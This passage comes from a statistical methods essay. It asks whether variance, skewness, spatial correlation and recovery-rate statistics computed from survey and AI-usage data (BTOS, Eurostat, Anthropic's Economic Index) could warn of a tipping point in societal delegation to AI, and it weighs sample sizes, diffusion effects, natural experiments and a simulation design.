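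Nobody has published the true variance of this share between states. If the share varied as much as adoption does, relative to its level, its standard deviation would be about 1.4 percentage points and its variance about 1.9 squared points. Even with all six waves pooled, the average sampling variance would be about 5.7 squared points, three times as large.

### Anthropic's minimum counts

Usage records also have large sampling errors in places with few conversations. If 32% of conversations are directive, as in November 2025, the standard error of that share is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 200), or 3.3 percentage points, for a country with Anthropic's minimum of 200 conversations. For a region with the minimum of 100, it is 4.7 points.

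These errors are large enough to hide even big changes. If a country had 200 conversations in each of two samples, the difference between its two shares would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so a fall of 7 points, as large as the global one between August and November 2025, would not be statistically significant. Reducing the standard error of a single share to 1 point would take about 2,200 independent conversations.

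Repeated conversations by the same users make these errors larger. If each user contributes m conversations and any two conversations by one user have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, D is 1.9, and the standard errors rise to 4.5 points for 200 conversations and 6.4 points for 100. With ten conversations per user, D is 3.7 and they rise to 6.3 and 9.0 points. Anthropic's documentation lists counts of conversations but not of users, so outside researchers have to guess the number of conversations per user, m. It gives confidence intervals for numerical measures, such as the autonomy score, but not for the directive share.

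The autonomy score may be easier to measure precisely. If scores within a country had a standard deviation of 1 on the five-point scale, the average of 200 independent conversations would have a standard error of 0.07. That is small compared with the 0.37 gap Anthropic found between Claude Code and its other products, but countries may differ much less than products do.

### Precision with 27, 51 or 722 units

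Even if every rate were exact, a small number of units would leave the warning statistics uncertain. For N independent units drawn from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the variance is √(2/(N − 1)), and the standard error of skewness is about √(6/N). If there is no spatial pattern, the standard error of Moran's I is about 1/√P, where P is the number of neighbouring pairs.

| Units | Relative error of variance | Error of skewness | Error of Moran's I |
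|---|---|---|---|
| 27 EU countries | 28% | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 51 (US states and Washington, D.C.) | 20% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 722 commuting zones | 5% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Real data often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which make the variance less reliable. Excess kurtosis is a common measure of such extremes. When it is 3, the relative error of the variance for 51 units rises from 20% to 31%.

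Skewness is even less robust. In the April 2026 data it was 0.16 for the 48 states, well within one standard error of zero. It would have been 0.40 without Hawaii and 0.03 without Wyoming. Changes in skewness would therefore mostly have reflected these two states, which had perhaps 60 to 80 responses each.

Moran's I depends on borders, and EU members share only 35 land borders with one another. Germany has eight of these, so an error in the German rate affects nearly a quarter of the comparisons. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus have no EU neighbour by land, so they contribute no comparisons. The 48 mainland US states and Washington, D.C. have 107 neighbouring pairs, compared with about 5,000 in the simulated landscapes in which Dakos and colleagues tested spatial correlation.

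Sampling error pulls Moran's I further toward zero because it adds differences that have no spatial pattern. If the true value were 0.4 and sampling error accounted for 10 of the 16 squared percentage points of observed variance, the observed value would be about 0.15. With a standard error of 0.10, a researcher could not confidently distinguish that value from no spatial pattern.

The EU's national adoption rates for 2025 range from 5.2% to 42.0%, which suggests a variance of about 85 squared percentage points. Eurostat limits the standard error to 2 percentage points, so the sampling variance is at most 4. The main obstacle in the EU data is therefore the small number of countries, 27. BTOS has nearly twice as many units, and its main obstacle is the much larger sampling error in each unit's estimate.

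Dividing the same responses among more units does not solve this. Each commuting zone would get an average of 27 responses per wave, so its rate would have a sampling variance of about 55 squared percentage points. If the true variance between zones were 6, a 50% rise in it would increase the observed variance by only 5%. Pooling six waves would make that increase 20%, which is close to the smallest increase detectable with 722 zones. But this assumes zones of equal size, when the smallest would have only a handful of responses.

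### The number of units needed to detect a rise

How many units would a researcher need to detect a 50% increase in the variance of fluctuations? An increase of that size would be an important warning, because in the equation for critical slowing down it corresponds to the coefficient a rising from 0.5 to 0.71.

The calculation uses the logarithm of the variance, which has a standard error of about √(2/(N − 1)). The difference between two independent waves then has a standard error of √(4/(N − 1)). A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so:

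N = 1 + 4 × (2.80 / 0.405)² ≈ 190

Following the same units in both waves reduces the number of units required, because much of the random variation is common to both waves and cancels out. If the units' values in the two waves have correlation r, the required N − 1 is multiplied by 1 − r².

| Correlation between waves | Units needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 144 |
| 0.7 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 37 |

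With a correlation of 0.9, 51 states would be enough, and 27 countries could detect a rise of about 60%. These figures assume normal distributions, independent units and no sampling error. If neighbouring states tend to move together, 51 states provide less information than 51 independent units would.

Sampling error alone can make a rise in the variance between states hard to detect in BTOS. Suppose the true variance rises from 6 to 9, or by 50%, while the sampling variance stays at 10. The observed variance then rises from 16 to 19, or by only 19%. If the true rates at the two dates have a correlation of 0.9, the observed rates have a correlation of only 0.38. Detecting the change would take about 910 units, and with 51 states the chance of detecting it is about 10%. Pooling six waves at each date raises this chance to about 40%.

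A high correlation between waves also has a drawback, because it usually comes from lasting differences between places, which do not grow when recovery slows. Suppose a, the share of each fluctuation that remains after one wave, is 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 then means that fluctuations make up only a fifth of the variance and lasting differences make up the rest. If a rises to 0.71, the variance of the fluctuations grows by half, but the total variance grows by only 10%. Detecting that increase would take about 660 units even with perfect measurements, so the figure of 37 is much too optimistic for this kind of warning.

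Repeated testing would also produce false alarms. A researcher who ran one independent test at the 5% level on each of 26 waves a year would expect 1.3 significant results a year by chance, and more if they tested several warning statistics. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these but require more units.

### Small-area estimation

Statisticians often deal with small samples through small-area estimation, which combines a place's own data with a prediction from other information. A simple version is:

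estimate = B × the place's own rate + (1 − B) × predicted rate

B = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

The true variance here is the variance of places around their predicted rates. Suppose it is 6 and the predicted rate is 18% everywhere. With a sampling variance of 25, Wyoming would have a B of 0.19, and its April rate of 27.4% would become 19.8%. A state with 1,950 responses would have a B of 0.89, so its estimate would stay close to its own rate. This adjustment gives better estimates for individual places on average, because an extreme rate from 60 responses is usually partly due to chance.

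The method is much less suitable for measuring the spread between places. If every state had a true variance of 6 and a sampling variance of 10, B would be 0.375, and the variance would be 16 for the raw rates but only 2.25 for the smoothed ones. A 50% rise in the true variance would then appear as a 19% rise in the variance of the smoothed rates if the statistician kept the old B, or an 89% rise if they recalculated it. Smoothing also adds no information about a state beyond its own responses and the prediction.

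Microsoft's estimates of AI use in US counties rely on neighbouring counties and demographics where users are few. If people in a small county suddenly began using AI much more than their neighbours, the model would pull the estimate back towards the neighbours' level. The estimate would then understate the kind of disturbance a researcher would want to study to see how AI use returns to its expected rate. Misra and colleagues also replace the model's results for 268 of the 3,143 counties with a simpler estimate based on age and state, for reasons that include unusual local readings and unreliable locations.

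Neighbouring counties are not always good predictors either. Misra and colleagues removed blocks of adjoining counties in the five most populous states and predicted those counties' rates with and without the spatial part of the model. Including it reduced the typical error by 10 to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but did not reduce it in Texas or New York.

The model's fitting procedure produces 4,000 sets of plausible county rates, which the published estimates summarise. A researcher with access to all 4,000 sets could compute the variance between counties within each set and average the results, which would avoid the artificial narrowing of the spread. But in a county with almost no users, the plausible rates would still come from the model's assumptions about age, urban character and neighbouring counties, so they could not show how quickly people there had recovered from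 a disturbance.

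## Could a warning be told apart from ordinary diffusion?

When a technology spreads through many places at different times, the differences in adoption between them first grow and then shrink. Variance, skewness and the pooled lag-one coefficient all change as this happens, even if every place recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. Anyone who wants to use these statistics as a warning first has to work out how diffusion alone would change them.

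### S-curves with different starting dates

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The logistic curve describes this S-shaped path:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − s)))

Here p is the adoption rate at time t, r is the speed of diffusion, and s is the date on which the place reaches 50%. The slope of the curve is r·p(1 − p), so a delay of one year makes the most difference halfway up. If places differ only in s, then:

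standard deviation between places ≈ r × (standard deviation of s) × p(1 − p)

The variance is the square of this, so it is proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The table assumes a speed of 0.7 a year, about Denmark's recent speed, and a standard deviation of one year in the dates.

| Average adoption rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 40 |
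| 20% | 11.2 | 125 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 306 |
| 80% | 11.2 | 125 |

At this speed, adoption takes 14 months to go from 10% to 20%, and the variance triples. Each place's distance from the average grows by a factor of 0.16/0.09 over those months, so the pooled lag-one coefficient is 1.78, well above the value of 1 that marks a tipping point. Between 50% and 80%, the coefficient is only 0.64. Skewness starts positive, because a few leaders are far ahead, and turns negative once only a few laggards remain.

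Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbouring places are, can also be high without a tipping point. Castellacci lists a 2024 study of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that applied a language model to text from over 1.1 million websites. The study found that AI spread like an epidemic between 2019 and 2021, through firms located near one another and through their networks and social capital.

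### Denmark and Romania in log-odds

Converting an adoption rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes the effect of different starting dates. On a logistic curve, log-odds rise by a constant r each year, so two places on the same curve stay the same distance apart in log-odds, however much the gap in percentage points grows.

The gap between Denmark and Romania in the share of enterprises using AI grew from 13.7 percentage points in 2023 to 36.8 in 2025. In log-odds it barely changed:

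- 2023: ln(0.152/0.848) − ln(0.015/0.985) = −1.72 + 4.18 = 2.47
- 2025: ln(0.420/0.580) − ln(0.052/0.948) = −0.32 + 2.90 = 2.58

*Digitalisation in Europe* (Eurostat, 2026) confirms the 2025 rates, rounded to 42% for Denmark and 5% for Romania. For 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the European Union* (Ionașcu, 2025) uses Eurostat's data to give 27.6% and 3.1%, a gap of 2.48 in log-odds. At the speed Denmark's log-odds are rising, that gap puts Romania a little under four years behind.

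Sampling error could easily account for the increase in the log-odds gap between Denmark and Romania from 2.47 to 2.58. In a simple random sample, the standard error of log-odds is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Denmark's survey had 4,557 respondents in 2023 and 4,071 in 2025. Eurostat's survey approaches an average of 5,800 firms per country. If Romania had that many respondents in each year, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about 0.13.

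The Danish figure for 2023 is uncertain because two official publications report it differently. Danmarks Statistik's *It-anvendelse i virksomheder 2023* (2023) puts AI use at 15% of firms, but *Faktaark* (2025), from Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives 12% from the same survey with the same number of respondents. The two publications agree on individual technologies, such as machine learning at about 7% of firms, so they probably differ in how they combined the answers. With 12%, the gap would have grown from 2.2 to 2.6, and sampling error would be unlikely to explain that increase.

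The starting year matters even more. Eurostat's rounded rates for 2021, 24% and 1%, give a gap of at least 3.0. Measured from that year, the gap would have shrunk by 2023, but mainly because of Denmark's doubtful fall to 15.2%.

Other countries fit a single curve less well. The table adds Finland, the EU as a whole and Bulgaria, whose rates come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2025 | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
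|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2% | 42.0% | 26.8 | 1.40 |
| Finland | 15.1% | 37.8% | 22.7 | 1.23 |
| EU | 8.1% | 20.0% | 11.9 | 1.04 |
| Bulgaria | 3.6% | 8.6% | 4.9 | 0.91 |
| Romania | 1.5% | 5.2% | 3.7 | 1.28 |

Denmark's rise in percentage points was over seven times Romania's, but their rises in log-odds were nearly equal. Bulgaria fell further behind Denmark on both scales, and the log-odds gap between them widened from 1.57 to 2.05. Cyprus also fell further behind the EU. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives 2024 rates of 7.90% for Cyprus and 13.48% for the EU, a gap of 0.6 in log-odds. The gap grew to about 0.9 in 2025, when Cyprus's rate was about 9%.

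Log-odds therefore correct for different starting dates but not for different speeds. If speeds differ, the variance of the log-odds will eventually rise without any loss of resilience. The scale also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If adoption in a country levels off at 60%, its log-odds will stop rising, and the country will appear to fall behind others with a higher ceiling.

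Diffusion can also separate countries into groups midway through an ordinary S-curve, because some started earlier than others. These groups might look like the two stable states of a system with a tipping point. Ionașcu grouped EU countries by the kinds of AI their enterprises used and found seven clusters in 2021, two in 2023 and three in 2024. He describes a leading group and a lagging group as permanent, but they could be a temporary result of different starting dates, and the survey variables he used changed from year to year.

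### Anthropic's convergence regression

The nearest published relative of a pooled lag-one statistic for AI comes from Anthropic's report of January 2026. It compares the AUI, the index of Claude use relative to working-age population, for US states in August and November 2025:

ln AUI(t) = α + β · ln AUI(t − 1) + error

An AUI of 1 means average use, and ln 1 is 0, so ln AUI is a state's distance from the average. Anthropic assumes that all states will eventually reach an AUI of 1. The coefficient β is then the share of that distance that remains after one quarter, and the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters.

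| Method | β | Half-life | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Least squares, weighted by workforce | 0.76 | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Instrument, weighted by working-age population | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Instrument, unweighted | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |

Anthropic used an instrument because chance errors in the August figures make states seem to converge, which lowers the ordinary estimate. On average:

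ordinary estimate = true β × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The instrument is how closely a state's mix of occupations, taken from separate data, matches the mix of work people do with Claude.

The estimates with the instrument are imprecise. Only the unweighted one differs from 1 at the 10% significance level, which implies a standard error of about 0.06. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to just over 1, which corresponds to a range from a half-life of eight months to no convergence.

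Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain much of the difference between 0.77 and 0.89. To explain all of it, noise would have to make up 13% of the August variance, since 0.77/0.89 is 0.87. If the AUI has a log-normal distribution, its Gini coefficient in August implies a variance of about 0.46 in ln AUI, and 13% of that corresponds to an error of roughly 25% in a typical state. But an average state had about 4,200 conversations in the sample, which gives an error of about 1.5%, and even Wyoming's error would have been only about 10%. Repeated conversations by the same people would increase these errors, but probably not enough.

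A better explanation is that the two methods measure different things. The estimate with the instrument uses only the differences in Claude use that states' occupations can predict, and by this estimate those differences shrank by about 11% in three months. It leaves out brief surges and dips in use, which lower the ordinary estimate. A test for critical slowing down would need to track those brief fluctuations.

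### Slower convergence in February 2026

Anthropic also measured inequality between places with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use per person is equal everywhere. For US states, it fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. For countries it hardly changed.

In Anthropic's data from February 2026, the Gini coefficient for states was still falling, but more slowly, and the one for countries had risen slightly since August. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24% of population-adjusted use, down from 30% in August. Anthropic raised its estimate of the time until states reach roughly equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9 years.

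If equal use again means closing 90% of the gap, β must have risen from between 0.77 and 0.89 to between 0.89 and 0.94. Someone watching for critical slowing down would see exactly the expected change, a coefficient moving towards 1. But the same rise occurs if part of each state's distance from the average is permanent. Suppose a state starts 1.0 above the average, and 0.6 of this reflects its industries and never goes away. The other 0.4 halves every quarter:

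| Quarter | Permanent part | Temporary part | Total | Share of previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The temporary part fades at the same speed throughout, but the measured coefficient rises from 0.80 to 0.93 because a growing share of what remains is permanent. This may plausibly explain the American data, since the AUI depends heavily on each state's mix of jobs.

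A rise in the Gini coefficient across countries needs a different explanation. If countries followed the same S-curve at different times, the ratio between high and low use would stay constant early on and then fall, so the coefficient would not rise. A rise means that use has grown faster in countries where it was already high, perhaps because more casual users signed up there.

### Recovery from shocks and short panels

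The convergence coefficient measures how quickly places catch up with one another, which is useful for economic policy. Eurofound's *Narrowing the digital divide* (2025) uses the idea of convergence to examine where digital gaps between EU member states are narrowing and where they are widening. A warning depends instead on how quickly a place returns to its own normal level after a disturbance. West Virginia could take 20 years to catch up with Colorado in AI use and still recover from a temporary drop in use within weeks.

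To measure recovery, a researcher can subtract each place's average over all waves, known as its fixed effect. This removes lasting differences but causes Nickell bias, as it does with the yearly scores of S&P 500 firms. A disturbance also shifts the average from which the researcher measures it, so the place seems to return to normal too quickly. In 1981 the economist Stephen Nickell derived the size of the bias, which with many places and T pairs of successive waves is approximately:

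bias ≈ −(1 + a) / (T − 1)

Twenty-four waves give 23 pairs of consecutive waves. If a, the share of a disturbance that remains after one wave, is 0.5, the bias is approximately −1.5/22, or −0.07. This approximation is poor when there are few waves or a is high, so the table uses Nickell's full formula.

| Waves | Estimate if a = 0.5 | Estimate if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
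| 24 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The bias partly hides a real loss of resilience. With four waves, if a rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the estimate would rise by only 0.23. The bias can also cause a false alarm. If an analyst adds each new wave to the panel and repeats the calculation, the estimate will climb from −0.04 to 0.43 even though a stays at 0.5. Using the same number of waves each time avoids this.

An estimate of a without fixed effects is usually too high and one with them is too low, so the two give a range. However, sampling error lowers both, and in a noisy survey the true value could be above the range. A place's average is also a poor estimate of its normal level while adoption is growing fast, so the researcher would have to remove each place's growth trend as well, which takes even more survey waves.

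### Shocks that reach every place at once

A new AI model usually becomes available in most places on the same day, but states respond to it differently. Subtracting the national average in each wave removes only the part of the response that all states share. Suppose a release raises adoption by 2 points in half the states and by 6 points in the other half, regardless of their earlier rates. The average rises by 4 points, and each state shifts by 2 points relative to it, which adds 4 squared points to the variance. The true variance between states in the Census Bureau's survey is about 6, so it would rise to about 10 without any change in resilience.

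Anthropic collected its February sample in the week it released Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the apparent slowdown in convergence could reflect which states adopted the new model first.

Changes in measurement are also common shocks, but they don't fade. The Census Bureau's rewording of its AI question in November 2025 and Anthropic's changes of classifier shifted all later figures. If such a change affects some places more than others, it looks like a disturbance from which those places never recover, and pushes the coefficient towards 1. For example, Denmark's survey added an item in 2025 on generating pictures, video or sound, which 18% of firms there chose. That item may have raised measured adoption more in countries with large media and advertising industries.

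The safest approach is to exclude any pair of waves if the measurement changed between them. To account for model releases, a researcher could compare places with similar industries and languages, which are more likely to respond alike.

### Outages, price changes and bans

Critical slowing down would be easier to detect after a known disturbance than in everyday fluctuations. The ideal disturbance would be sudden, temporary and unrelated to local conditions, and would affect only some places. It would also recur, because a single recovery time doesn't show whether recovery is getting slower.

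**Outages** are sudden and frequent, but they usually affect a whole service worldwide. Time zones provide some contrast, since a failure at 9 a.m. in London interrupts the working day there but happens at 1 a.m. in Los Angeles. Measuring the recovery would require hourly data. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) examines hourly use, but the data released with it are monthly totals.

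In Anthropic's daily figures, tax questions surged in April and dropped sharply the day after the filing deadline. This rapid return to normal is little evidence of resilience, because people stopped asking once they had filed their returns.

Outages also push use in the wrong direction for this purpose, because they reduce it. The feared transition is from little delegation to a lot, so resilience here means that an accidental increase in delegation fades. If people resume using AI an hour after an outage ends, this shows how well established their use is, but it doesn't show whether they would resist delegating more.

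**Bans** have the same limitation, but they affect one country at a time and last longer. Action by Italy's data protection authority led to ChatGPT being blocked there for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing the block also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to work without it. The study measures the speed of recovery from a single disturbance, but researchers would need comparable disturbances at several dates to detect whether recovery is slowing.

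**Temporary price cuts** fit the purpose best because they can raise delegation and then end. Suppose an AI company offers a free month of an agent in 10 states, where people had been delegating the same share of their work as people in the other 40. By the end of the month, they delegate 4 percentage points more than people in the other states. If the gap is 1 point a month later, a is 0.25 per month. If the company repeats the offer a year later, and the gap again reaches 4 points but is still 3 points a month after the offer ends, a has risen to 0.75. Comparing the two groups of states removes national trends and common shocks.

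Measurement would still be a problem. If each state's figure had a standard error of 2 points, as adoption rates do in an average state, each estimate of a would have a standard error of about 0.2, and a rise from 0.25 to 0.75 would fall just short of statistical significance. People might also keep using the agent after the offer because they had found it useful, as happens in ordinary diffusion. A researcher would need to check whether they could still do the work without it.

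### A simulation test

Before applying a warning statistic to real data, researchers can find out how often it would mislead them by simulating societies with and without a tipping point. Let D be the share of work that people in a state delegate to AI. In a society without a tipping point, D moves towards a level G(t) that rises smoothly as AI improves:

D(t+1) = D(t) + 0.5·[G(t) − D(t)] + noise

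Half of any deviation disappears in each wave, so a is always 0.5. A simple equation with a tipping point is:

D(t+1) = D(t) + D(t)·[D(t) − c]·[1 − D(t)] + noise

Delegation fades towards zero if D is below c and grows until people delegate everything if D is above c. Near zero, a fraction a = 1 − c of a small deviation remains after one wave. If better AI lowers c from 0.5 to 0.1, a rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

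The simulation should then imitate the real data:

1. Give 51 simulated states different starting dates, speeds and lasting differences.
2. Choose G(t) so that average delegation follows the same path in both kinds of society until the date of the test. Otherwise, the statistic could distinguish them by their averages alone.
3. Add sampling error, common shocks and a change of question.
4. Run each kind of society 1,000 times and calculate the statistic in every run.
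5. Set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the societies without a tipping point exceed it. These are the false alarms.
6. Count the societies with a tipping point that cross it without an earlier alarm. These are the misses.

The formulas already show how three statistics should respond to each change:

| Simulated change | Variance of rates | Variance of log-odds | Coefficient a, after removing each state's own level and trend |
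|---|---|---|---|
| Same S-curve, different starting dates | Rises, then falls | Constant | Constant |
| Different speeds | Changes | Changes | Constant |
| Larger disturbances | Rises | Rises | Constant |
| New question with uneven effects | Usually jumps | Usually jumps | Rises if the panel includes the break |
| Slower recovery | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The variance of adoption rates would not reliably distinguish a warning from ordinary diffusion. A threshold set for a society with stable adoption would give a false alarm in nearly every run in which adoption rose from 10% to 20%, because the variance would triple. A threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms would miss most real losses of resilience.

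The variance of log-odds would give fewer false alarms but many misses. In the earlier example with large lasting differences between states, a rise in a from 0.5 to 0.71 increased the total variance by only 10%. With 51 states and perfect measurements, a test comparing two waves would detect this increase about 12% of the time.

How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common tipping points are. If one society in ten were approaching one, a detection rate of 12% and a false alarm rate of 5% would make only about 21% of alarms correct. With the same false alarm rate and a detection rate of 80%, 64% would be correct. Nobody knows what proportion of societies are approaching a tipping point in delegation to AI.

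The coefficient a is the most promising of the three, since among these changes only slower recovery and a change in the survey questions should raise it. But estimating it takes many survey waves, and it would miss some abrupt changes even with perfect data. In Park and colleagues' simulations, random fluctuations pushed people into dependence while recovery was still fairly fast. The test should therefore include runs with strong disturbances, and also runs in which recovery slows but no abrupt change follows. Researchers should also repeat it with other models of delegation, such as Huang and Vishnoi's, in which skill declines as people delegate more, because a statistic that works for only one equation could easily fail in a real economy.
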